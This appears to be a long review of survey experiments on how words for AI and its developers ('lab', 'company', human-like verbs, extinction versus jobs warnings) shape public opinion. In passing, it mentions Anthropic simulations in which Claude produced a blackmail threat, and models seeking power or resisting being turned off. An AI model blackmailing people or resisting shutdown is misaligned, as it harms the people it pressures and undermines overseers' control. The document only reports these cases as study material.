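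People who worry about AI aren't the only ones who dislike the word "lab". Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, said on a podcast in early 2026 that a lab is "a sort of quasi-communist thing at universities" and that his competitors are corporations. He was partly mocking universities, which he said move "like a snail".

Some places where people discuss AI risk are replacing "labs" with "companies". LessWrong, a forum where much of that discussion happens, renamed its "AI Frontier Labs" topic page *Frontier AI Companies*. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours switched to "companies" in about 2024. Journalists still use "labs" freely. Axios' *The labs and the buzzwords behind AI's big bets* introduces the leading "AI labs" by describing their business contracts, subscriptions and plans for advertising.

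### What "lab" picks out

The main defence of "lab" is that it identifies a particular group of firms. Many businesses now call themselves AI companies, including the data-analysis firm Palantir and start-ups that put their own interface on ChatGPT. In replies to the forum post, JP Addison and Matthew Barnett pointed out that listeners understand "lab" to mean a firm that trains large models. In response, sawyer said that "AI bananas" would identify these firms equally well, and that "frontier AI company" does so without misleading anyone. Barnett replied that "lab" is already in wide use, and that experiments really are a large part of these firms' work.

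"Frontier AI company" is the more precise term because it refers to the same firms and identifies them as businesses. It is longer, though, and "frontier" is jargon that flatteringly suggests exploration. The Bell Labs comparison also favours the critics more than it first appears to, because people called the research arm a lab and AT&T a company.

One of the critics' arguments, the forum post's claim that nobody ever called Facebook a lab, is now out of date. Axios lists Facebook's parent company, Meta, among the "AI labs", and in 2025 Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. "Lab" now seems to apply to firms that train large models, whether or not they began as research groups.

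This debate is about whether the word is accurate, not whether it changes what people think. The survey researcher David Moss wrote under the post that the latter question "seems testable". He predicted that "labs" would get better ratings, including for responsibility and safety, but added that intuitions about such cases aren't very reliable. No published survey experiment appears to have randomised the two words since then, so the evidence below is indirect.

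### Whom people trust with AI

If "lab" makes people think of university research, its effect should depend on how much more they trust universities than businesses. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a June 2018 survey that asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various bodies to develop AI. About half had a "great deal" or a "fair amount" of confidence in university researchers, compared with 44 per cent for tech companies. An appendix published by the research centre GovAI gives average scores of 1.56 for university researchers and 1.44 for tech companies on a scale from 0 to 3, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation and barely large enough to rule out chance. Non-profit organisations also scored 1.44, and the example respondents saw was OpenAI, then a non-profit.

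Newer surveys show a wider gap between confidence in universities and confidence in companies. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that 50 per cent of people in advanced economies had high confidence in universities and research institutions to develop and use AI in the public's interest, compared with 30 per cent for big technology companies and 23 per cent for commercial organisations. In emerging economies, the figures were 58, 55 and 39 per cent, so an association with universities would add almost nothing to a big technology company's standing there.

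Anthropic (2026), which itself builds AI, published a late-2025 survey of 51,993 Americans. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, compared with 20 per cent for the federal government and 43 per cent for independent experts. The figure in a 2018 survey was 44 per cent, but that question was about "tech companies" rather than "AI companies", so the difference is weak evidence of any change over time.

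These respondents were judging different institutions, and changing only the label would presumably have a much smaller effect. Suppose, for illustration, that hearing "lab" led one person in ten to judge OpenAI as they would a university. In the advanced economies, where the gap between universities and big technology companies is 20 points, confidence in OpenAI would rise by 2 points, which is too little for most surveys to detect.

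However, many people have no settled view of who should be in charge of AI, so word choice could influence them more. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose a body, more than half picked a partnership, either between countries or between government and business, and fewer chose private firms or the US government.

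Greater trust in the firms might not change views on AI policy either. In the 2018 survey, trust in companies, governments or international bodies did not predict support for developing AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that people with more confidence in the institutions were more willing to accept AI systems, with a correlation of 0.52. But someone who is generally optimistic about technology will score high on both, so this doesn't show that raising trust would raise acceptance.

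### "Lab-grown" meat

The other indirect evidence comes from meat grown from animal cells, which is sometimes called "lab-grown". Most of the firms developing it prefer "cultivated". When the US Department of Agriculture asked for suggested names in 2021, the groups that proposed "lab-grown" came mainly from the conventional meat industry. Conventional producers evidently expected "lab" to hurt their competitors, whereas AI's critics think it flatters AI firms.

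The experiments mostly support the meat producers. Bryant and Barnett (2019), in *What's In a Name?*, showed each of 185 people one of four names and asked for the first words that came to mind. For "lab grown meat", 16 per cent of the associations concerned artificiality and 14 per cent disgust, compared with 3 and 2 per cent for "clean meat". Another 7 per cent of the "lab grown meat" associations concerned science, and people rated those as mildly positive on average.

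Everyone then read the same one-sentence description of the product, with only the name changed, and rated it on a five-point scale. The average rating was 2.76 for "lab grown" and 3.43 for "clean" (d of about 0.8). The study had fewer than 50 people per name, so it probably overstates the effect. "Clean" also favors the product by implying that other meat is dirty. "Cultured" averaged 3.22, which was not a statistically significant difference from "lab grown".

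Malerich and Bryant (2022), in *Nomenclature of cell-cultivated meat & seafood products*, showed 2,653 American adults a picture of packaged beef, chicken or salmon under one of nine names. They asked participants what the product was, then had them rate how appealing it looked and how safe it would be to eat on five-point scales. The table gives the results for six of the names.

| Name | Chicken: identified correctly (%) | Chicken: appeal | Chicken: safety | Beef: appeal | Beef: safety |
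|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-grown | 96.0 | 1.89 | 3.39 | 2.26 | 3.93 |
| Cell-cultivated | 93.7 | 2.02 | 3.82 | 1.99 | 3.76 |
| Cell-cultured | 89.5 | 2.29 | 3.96 | 1.95 | 3.96 |
| Cell-based | 81.7 | 1.95 | 3.87 | 2.13 | 3.92 |
| Cultured | 54.6 | 2.53 | 4.13 | 2.10 | 3.90 |
| Cultivated | 42.2 | 2.45 | 4.04 | 2.21 | 4.03 |

"Lab-grown" chicken was much less appealing than "cultured" or "cultivated" chicken, but about half the people who read those two names did not realise what the product was, and some took it for ordinary farmed chicken. Most people understood "cell-based" and "cell-cultivated", and "lab-grown" chicken was about as appealing as chicken with those names, though its safety rating stood out as low. For beef, "lab-grown" did no worse than the other names on appeal or safety. Each combination of name and meat had only about 100 readers, so the difference between chicken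 and beef may be due to chance.

Part of the penalty for "lab-grown" may therefore come from readers knowing what they are being offered. *Cell-based, cell-cultured, cell-cultivated, cultured, or cultivated* (2023) supports this reading. It tested five names without "lab" and found that once participants had read an explanation of the terms, the names no longer affected their interest in tasting or buying the products.

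Food Ingredients First's *Beyond “lab-grown”* describes the newest study, an online experiment with 1,662 consumers in the United States and Germany. In hypothetical purchases, Americans were willing to pay up to $1.97 more for cultivated meat, and Germans up to €0.78 more, when the label used a term such as "cultured" instead of "lab-grown". In Tufts University's *New Research Examines How Naming Shapes Consumer Acceptance of Cultivated Meat* (2026), the lead author, Katherine Fuller, says people wary of unfamiliar food were less willing to choose it whatever its name. People who already distrust AI may be just as hard to sway with a different label.

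### Experts or an accident

The meat results don't transfer directly to AI, because much of the aversion to "lab-grown" was disgust at unnatural food, which has no obvious counterpart in a chatbot. The weaker finding on safety is more relevant. In the replies to the forum post, Kat Woods suggested that "lab" brings to mind mad scientists and creations that escape, which might help people who want to warn about AI. The theory that the COVID-19 virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan probably strengthened that association.

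The effect of "lab" may depend largely on which kind of laboratory comes to mind. Labs that handle dangerous germs or nuclear weapons have a reputation for danger, as sawyer noted, but computer labs don't. A speaker can influence which kind people think of by adding a word or two, such as by saying "research lab" in one sentence and "containment" in the next.

A reader could also make both associations at once, picturing honest experts handling something dangerous, and so trust the firm more and fear an accident more. Researchers who measured only trust would then conclude that "lab" helps AI developers, while those who measured only risk perception would conclude that it hurts them. The choice of word might also affect which laws readers want, since fear of an accident is a reason for inspections, and distrust of a firm's motives is a reason to make it pay for the harm it causes.

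The effect of "company" is just as hard to predict. The word reminds people of profit, and few Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology. But it is also an ordinary word, and may make an AI developer seem no more alarming than a phone manufacturer. It may also bring familiar remedies to mind. In Anthropic's survey, 47 per cent of people chose holding "AI companies" legally liable for harm as one of their top three ways to make AI benefit humanity, though nobody was shown a version of that option that said "labs".

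Any effect is likely to be smallest among people who follow AI closely. As sawyer admits, the word "lab" alone now brings OpenAI to mind, so its older associations have faded. Trevor Levin, another forum user, avoids the word because people outside the field don't know what an "AI lab" is and may conclude that it is something other than a company. Among insiders, listeners probably learn more about the speaker than about the firm from the choice of word, which is another case of information leakage. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, generally says "AI companies" and finds that people in effective altruism circles sometimes don't understand whom she means.

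The label will also matter less when a message names the firm. In 2018, Facebook scored 0.85 for trust to develop AI and Microsoft scored 1.40, a gap more than four times as large as the one between university researchers and tech companies. In an American reputation ranking of 100 well-known brands, Axios (2026) placed Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th, although journalists call both of them labs.

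## "AI", "algorithm" and machines that "think": naming the system

Writers can call the same software "AI", an "algorithm" or a "computer program", and can say that it "thinks" and "decides" or that people use it to produce text. Critics believe that human-like verbs lead the public to overrate these systems and forget who built them. In June 2026 researchers published the most direct test of that belief so far and found that the verbs had almost no effect. Changing the noun has made more difference, partly because the nouns refer to different things.

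### Ten names for one system

Researchers who study how people react to automated decisions have used many terms for the systems involved. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues suspected that the choice of term was affecting the results. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022), they showed 397 people, most of them British, one of ten terms with no further description. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than "computer", more capable than "algorithm" or "machine learning", and more human-like than most of the other terms. The term accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in how familiar people found the system and 11 per cent in how complex they thought it was.

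These effects are large but not very surprising. A person who reads "computer" probably thinks of a laptop, which would seem more familiar than a "sophisticated statistical model". The same people also judged whether the system would do worse or better than a human at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. In these comparisons, no term differed significantly from "artificial intelligence", and no difference exceeded 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that once people had to compare the system with a human, they may have treated every term as "not a human".

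In a second experiment, 622 people read about a system that either assigned maintenance jobs in a factory or judged call-centre staff from recordings of their calls. The text used one of six terms for the system or described a human manager instead. Overall, people rated the decisions as fairer when the text said "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model" than when it said "artificial intelligence". They also trusted the system more when it was called either of those names or "robot" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". But "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of the six terms for judging staff and the worst for assigning jobs. That reversal may be due to chance, because each combination of term and task had only about 44 readers, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger.

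The experiment does show that the choice of term can change a study's conclusion. Earlier research had found that people trusted an algorithm to assign work about as much as they trusted a manager. Langer and colleagues found the same when they called the system a "computer program" or "robot", but found significantly less trust in the system than in the manager when they used any of the other four terms, including "algorithm".

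Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey also included two tests of this kind, reported in *Appendix C*. In one, they asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" needed careful management. The term made no significant difference, and 82 per cent of Americans agreed that these technologies needed it. In the other, respondents picked which of ten applications used "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". The term changed the answers for nine of the ten, including Google Search and driverless cars. People asked about "automation" picked about one more application on average than people asked about "AI". So people polled about "AI" and people polled about "automation" have partly different machines in mind.

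### "Killer robots"

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has called since 2013 for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Diplomats discussing the same weapons at the United Nations call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The phrase "killer robots" recalls films such as *The Terminator*, and its opponents complain that it replaces argument with science fiction.

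In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey experiment on whether films about frightening armed machines affect Americans' views of autonomous weapons. People who had watched more of these films were more opposed to the weapons, but this is only a correlation, and people who like such films may differ from others in many ways. Reminding respondents of popular culture during the survey did not strengthen their opposition, though it should have if the phrase "killer robots" worked by calling those films to mind.

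Facts about the weapons seem to matter more than their name. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans' opposition softened when the weapons would protect American troops. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka later found that opposition depended heavily on whether the weapons made more or fewer mistakes than weapons under human control. Campaigners who say "killer robots" may still get more attention from journalists, which these surveys did not measure.

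### The case against "think" and "decide"

Anthropomorphism means describing a machine as if it were a person. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue against it in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group. They say chatbots are products that calculate likely next words, so writers should say that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs", not that it "changed its mind". They argue that human-like descriptions are inaccurate and make the machine seem responsible for harm, which helps the developer avoid blame. In their view, such descriptions also support the industry's claims about how capable its products are, and draw attention from present harms, such as biased decisions, to hypothetical ones from a future superintelligence.

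Emily Tucker, who runs a privacy centre at Georgetown Law, announced in 2022 that she would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The linguist Emily Bender objects to "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements because the word suggests that the chatbot perceives things. Critics also worry that people who hear that a system "understands" language will trust it with medical or financial decisions it can't handle.

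Human-like language has a reasonable defence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to assume it wants to win, whether or not it wants anything. The plain alternatives can also mislead. "People use the model to write code" suggests that someone directs each step, but AI agents now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That ability also weakens the critics' claim that the industry's talk of capable agents is mostly hype, but not their point about who is responsible for harm.

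Bender was one of the researchers who first tested the worry about trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented 16 products, such as a tutoring app and a legal adviser, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each. They showed 954 people pairs of similar products, one described in each style, and asked which they would trust more for their own use or which would give better results for its users. When asked about their own use, people chose the product with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 50 and 52 per cent.

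The style did seem to matter for some products. People preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation services, but they preferred plain descriptions of drones in one of the two studies. Many of those who explained their choices said they had picked the product that would do less damage if it failed. One wrote that they would sooner trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. The team included well-known critics of human-like language, so a wish to defend it is unlikely to explain the null result.

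### Paired texts for 815 readers

Critics are concerned about more than trust in a product, and Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a wider set of opinions with longer texts. Between January and May 2026 they recruited 900 people in the United States with no background in computer science, and analysed responses from the 815 who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about the reading. Participants completed surveys before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. The excerpts were about either large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, or recommendation systems, which choose what Netflix or Amazon shows each customer.

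For both topics, the researchers wrote a human-like version and a plain version with the same substance. In the plain versions, they replaced verbs that suggest a person, so a model "processes" a problem instead of "thinking about" it. They also rewrote sentences to present the system as a tool rather than the one acting. In the human-like text on language models, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while in the plain text nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Recommendation systems were "smart engines" in the human-like version and "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use in the plain one.

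A fifth group, of 97 people, read unedited warnings about AI. These were excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude produced a blackmail threat. This group served to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all.

The surveys' 13 outcomes covered who was to blame when someone used AI and harm resulted, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. The table shows the average change between the two surveys for the three outcomes measured on five-point scales.

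| Text | Readers | Humans may lose control | Safety testing works | AI is good for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Warnings about AI | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

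When the two topics are averaged, the human-like and plain versions differ by only about 0.03 points on each of these outcomes.

### How small an effect the test could find

The researchers used Bayes factors, as in the study of disease names. A factor of 7 in favour of "no effect" means the data were seven times as likely if the wording did nothing as if it had an effect of roughly the size the researchers specified in advance. They treated anything below 3 as inconclusive. With both topics combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect, with factors between about 4 and 9. The other outcome, whether AI would match human teachers within 10 to 20 years, was inconclusive.

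These figures depend on the effect size that Hou and colleagues assumed. They took a typical effect to be an eighth of the scale, or half a point on the five-point questions and 12.5 percentage points on the yes-or-no ones. That is large for a wording effect, since the gap between "climate change" and "global warming" in 2009 was 6 points. They also ran the analysis for each topic separately, assuming effects half as large. Of the 26 results, 17 had favoured no effect under the original assumption, but only five did under the smaller one. The others became inconclusive rather than showing that wording matters, because a study of this size can't easily tell a small effect from none.

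The rule of thumb for sample sizes also suggests that the combined comparison, with 366 readers of human-like text and 352 of plain text, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. That is about 10 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. The Bayes factors for the five-point questions allow a tighter conclusion, that the true gap between the two versions on each question is probably less than 0.2 points.

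The readers' prior exposure may also have reduced the effect. About 89 per cent had used a chatbot, and all had presumably read for years about machines that "learn" and "think". As with the earlier pretreatment problem, a few pages of plainer verbs may not undo that exposure.

### What the warnings changed

People who read the warnings became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The Bayes factors in favour of these changes were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's content may matter more than its style, as the experiments on nuclear weapons also suggest.

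The warning group had no control group that answered both surveys without reading anything, and the researchers compared its answers only with its own earlier ones. This is a modest weakness for the question about society, because the question was the same both times and opinion in the other four groups rose slightly. Some readers may have guessed what the researchers expected after three alarming articles in a row. The researchers also didn't check whether the change lasted.

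For safety testing and loss of control, the two surveys asked different questions, so a change between them is hard to interpret. The first survey included the mild statement that AI can influence people's opinions, and the second included the stronger statement that humans may be unable to turn off advanced systems. Agreement fell in every group, most likely because the later statements were harder to accept. The researchers called the result for the warning group inconclusive. But agreement fell by only 0.14 points in that group and by an average of about 0.5 in the others, which suggests that the warnings made readers more worried about losing control. The gap is smaller, about 0.2 points, if the warning group is compared only with people who read about language models, the closest topic.

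The warnings also often described AI in human terms, so this group's results can't show how people would have responded to the same facts in plain words. Such a version would be hard to write. When a model seeks power or blackmails an executive, the behaviour matters because it resembles a person's, and plain verbs would leave out much of what the reader needs to know.

Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, to test whether human-like texts would lead them to write in the same way. The researchers found no clear sign that they did. People who had read the warnings used somewhat more human-like phrases afterwards. The researchers call this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own threshold.

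### Telling people what AI is

Explicit claims about a machine seem to have more effect than verbs that only imply them. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 people, which described an AI as able to govern itself, able to feel, both or neither. Describing it as able to feel made people more inclined to think that AI deserves moral consideration, but had inconsistent effects on their policy preferences. Describing it as self-governing made people see AI as more threatening, but did not change which policies they preferred. The pandemic experiments also usually raised fear without raising support for a policy.

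A definition can have the opposite effect. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to define AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data", and then to add that it is not aware or conscious as humans are. The institute, an American non-profit that tests messages for campaigners, wants the public to think about biased data and corporate power. It reports that people who had expected AI to take over human society seemed reassured when they read that AI has no consciousness, and began to talk about it as something people can control. It is debatable whether that reassurance was fair, because a system can be dangerous without being conscious.

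The evidence that the definition eases fears of an AI takeover is limited. The FrameWorks Institute surveyed 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, but its finding that these fears eased comes from focus groups with 36 people and from interviews. In the 2024 interviews, people read passages that opened with the definition and went on to discuss corporate power or social bias, and those topics may have drawn attention away from a takeover as much as the definition did. In a pilot survey of 250 people, answers to nine questions about AI became more accurate after participants read a definition. But every participant read one, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice.

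The main surveys included people who read no message. A passage explaining that humans choose the data, design the system and interpret its results lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 to 6 per cent. The first survey also tested the two definitions alone, but the institute's published results don't include those tests. The institute warns that its preferred definition could backfire, because people who learn that AI lacks human awareness may conclude that it also doesn't make human errors.

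### How far the null results answer the critics

Much of the case against human-like language is about accuracy and does not depend on surveys. If "the chatbot changed its mind" is false, an editor has a reason to cut it whether or not it misleads readers, just as a newspaper may prefer "climate crisis" because it thinks the term accurate. A survey that finds wording has no effect on readers can't settle whether a language model understands anything.

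The experiments are evidence against the claim that human-like descriptions make the public trust AI much more or expect much more of it. They also give little support to the claim about blame. The plain text on recommendation systems repeatedly said that companies use them, yet its readers ranked the responsibility of users, developers and the AI itself much as other readers did. The scenarios they judged mostly involved chatbots and writing assistants, so a closer match between the text and the questions might have shown a larger effect. Courts and legislatures also decide who pays for harm, and no experiment has tested whether this wording affects judges or lawmakers.

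Critics have a stronger reply about chatbots that talk like people. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji focus on users who became isolated or delusional after long conversations with a friendly chatbot that called itself "I". Hou and colleagues tested descriptions of AI, not conversations with it, so their results don't show how a chatbot should address a lonely teenager.

The claim that years of headlines about machines that "think" have shifted public attention towards superintelligence also remains open. To test it, researchers would have to vary the wording people see over months, for example by changing the headlines in a news app for a random half of its readers. No one appears to have published such a trial.

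## Extinction, lost jobs and harm to children: which danger a message names

Many critics of phrases such as "machines that think" also complain, more broadly, that warnings about superintelligence distract the public from harm AI is already doing. People who fear extinction worry that they would win more support by talking about jobs or children instead. Both concerns are about emphasis frames.

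Two studies of extinction warnings published in 2025 measured different things, so both can be right even though their results seem to conflict. The warnings made readers more concerned about catastrophe in one study and came last out of six themes in the other.

### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' complaint that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. Participants saw either no headlines or a set of five with their opening sentences. One set warned of catastrophe, another covered present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third described benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*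 so that the sets would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second rise could be chance. In the third experiment, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

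One result did support the critics. In the second experiment, which had 3,000 participants, half of them British, the catastrophe headlines lowered ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, the ratings rose by 0.11 points, and the true change was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. The earlier fall was most likely due to chance, though it might have been real among the British participants, since the third experiment included none. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, name no funder in the article's main text.

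A warning about one danger can lower people's opinion of AI in general. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report an experiment with 2,142 Americans, some of whom read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. On a scale from −100 to 100, these participants rated AI's effect on the environment 29 points lower than people who read nothing. They also rated its effect on humanity 10.5 points lower, although the text was only about energy. Citing a scientist rather than a news article made little difference.

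People don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. A survey respondent can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a parliamentary committee has time for only a few hearings. If extinction warnings do crowd out attention to present harms, they probably do so in news coverage and on committee agendas. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of attention to present problems.

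### Why a message that ranks last can still raise concern

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, with three on each. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and name no outside funder.

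In a MaxDiff survey, each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each did this 15 times and so saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last.

A message's score goes up when people choose it as the most compelling and down when they choose it as the least. People make one choice of each kind on every screen, so the scores balance out around zero and some theme has to come last. The test had no comparison group that read no message, and nobody reported how worried they were about AI before and after reading.

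Suppose that six messages would raise support for an AI law by 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 percentage points (invented numbers). If respondents could judge this perfectly, the sixth message would lose every comparison even though it raised support by 5 points. The ranking would look the same if all six messages reduced support and the sixth reduced it most. MaxDiff can't distinguish these cases, but an experiment with a group that reads no message can. Extinction warnings could therefore raise concern in Zurich's experiments and still finish last in Seismic's ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite polls in which about 60 per cent of people are concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's own survey of five countries, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs.

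The ranking also assumes that people know what persuades them. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared such judgments with measured persuasion for about 150 pairs of messages. The message people expected to be more persuasive was more persuasive only 58 per cent of the time.

With three messages per theme, a single message can also change a theme's position. One mental health message, in which the speaker says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from zero. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, so its low rank doesn't depend much on who took part, but it could still depend on the three messages used for that theme.

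Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why extinction warnings have little effect: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The team concedes that nobody has directly shown that these tendencies affect responses to AI warnings.

Asking people why they reject an extinction warning gives more direct evidence. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Polling found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a second survey that asked people for their reasons. Among those who disagreed, 36 per cent said that other problems mattered more, 23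 per cent that AI would not cause extinction, 22 per cent that it was not a threat yet, and only 3 per cent that the idea was science fiction.

Many objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war, so they may have disagreed with how the statement ranked AI without thinking the danger trivial. One respondent thought the danger was far off because Siri could not reliably take dictation, but this "not yet" objection has probably become less convincing since 2023.

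A speaker with more time can answer such objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard followed by a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But the survey had no comparison group, and an audience whose median estimate began at 50 per cent is not typical of the public.

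### Lost jobs and unsigned petitions

Jobs ranked first in the Seismic survey, which was meant to find out what would make people act. Petition signing is one of the few actions that researchers have tested with a control group that read nothing. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), with funding from the Italian province of Bolzano. Participants read either nothing or one of three statements about automation and AI by an invented politician. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, and the balanced one combined the two.

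The researchers then asked people whether politicians should intervene and invited them to sign one of three petitions, or none. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with people who read nothing.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Give job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
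| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The warning about jobs persuaded people that politicians should act, but it didn't make them more willing to sign and gave them little idea of what politicians should do. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, regulation and education, by similar amounts. The exception was a tax on robots, which had more support among readers of the pessimistic statement than among readers of the optimistic one.

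Almost 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did so when given a link to Change.org at the end of the survey. A message test that asks people what they would do is therefore likely to greatly overstate how many will act.

About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a follow-up survey, and Battiston and colleagues found no remaining difference between the groups. They concluded that the effect had disappeared, which is plausible but weakly supported. With about 750 people per group, the follow-up could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more. The original effect was about that large, so half of it could have remained without being detected.

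These results don't contradict the Seismic ranking, because the best of six messages may still not persuade people to sign anything. Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This could explain why concern about jobs doesn't lead people to sign. Public concern may also have grown between the two studies, as news stories mentioned layoffs and AI together more often.

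There is less evidence on harm to children. All three of Seismic's messages about children performed similarly well, and people without children ranked the theme second. In the five-country survey, 69 per cent of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. But none of the experiments with a no-message group tested a warning about children, so it is unclear whether such a warning would increase support for AI rules in general or only for rules about children's chatbots.

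That difference matters to Trippenbach and colleagues, who hope that campaigns about jobs and children will also lead to laws that reduce catastrophic risk. They point out that independent audits and safety testing before release could serve both purposes, but acknowledge that a campaign could win parental controls and nothing more. Whether it is honest to campaign on one danger to win action on another is a separate question.

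### Fear, hope and a remedy

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the first tests of an extinction warning, run in March 2020 on 1,936 Americans with funding from the Charles Koch Foundation, a free-market philanthropy. Participants read a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", a sentence saying that it could solve many of the world's problems, both sentences, or neither. Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.41 after the warning, 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.50 with neither. Only the difference between the warning and the hopeful sentence was statistically significant.

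Participants also saw different pictures. Images of killer robots from films had no effect on their own, but support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw them with the warning and highest (2.70) among people who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful sentence. These were the two extremes of 16 combinations, each seen by about 120 people, so the gap between them probably overstates the true effect.

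Longer texts have had larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment funded by Georgia State University, Americans read mock news articles of about 400 words on AI's risks or benefits. On a seven-point scale, the risk article lowered expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, education and other parts of life by 0.8 points, compared with reading only a definition of AI. The benefit article raised them by 0.4. Support for federal regulation rose by only 0.2 points after the risk article and did not fall after the benefit article. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to read, so the groups may have differed in patience. This could explain some of the effect.

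Brodeur and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Their warning about electricity lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 29 points but raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 5 points. One reason may be that many people already want AI regulated, which leaves fewer people to persuade.

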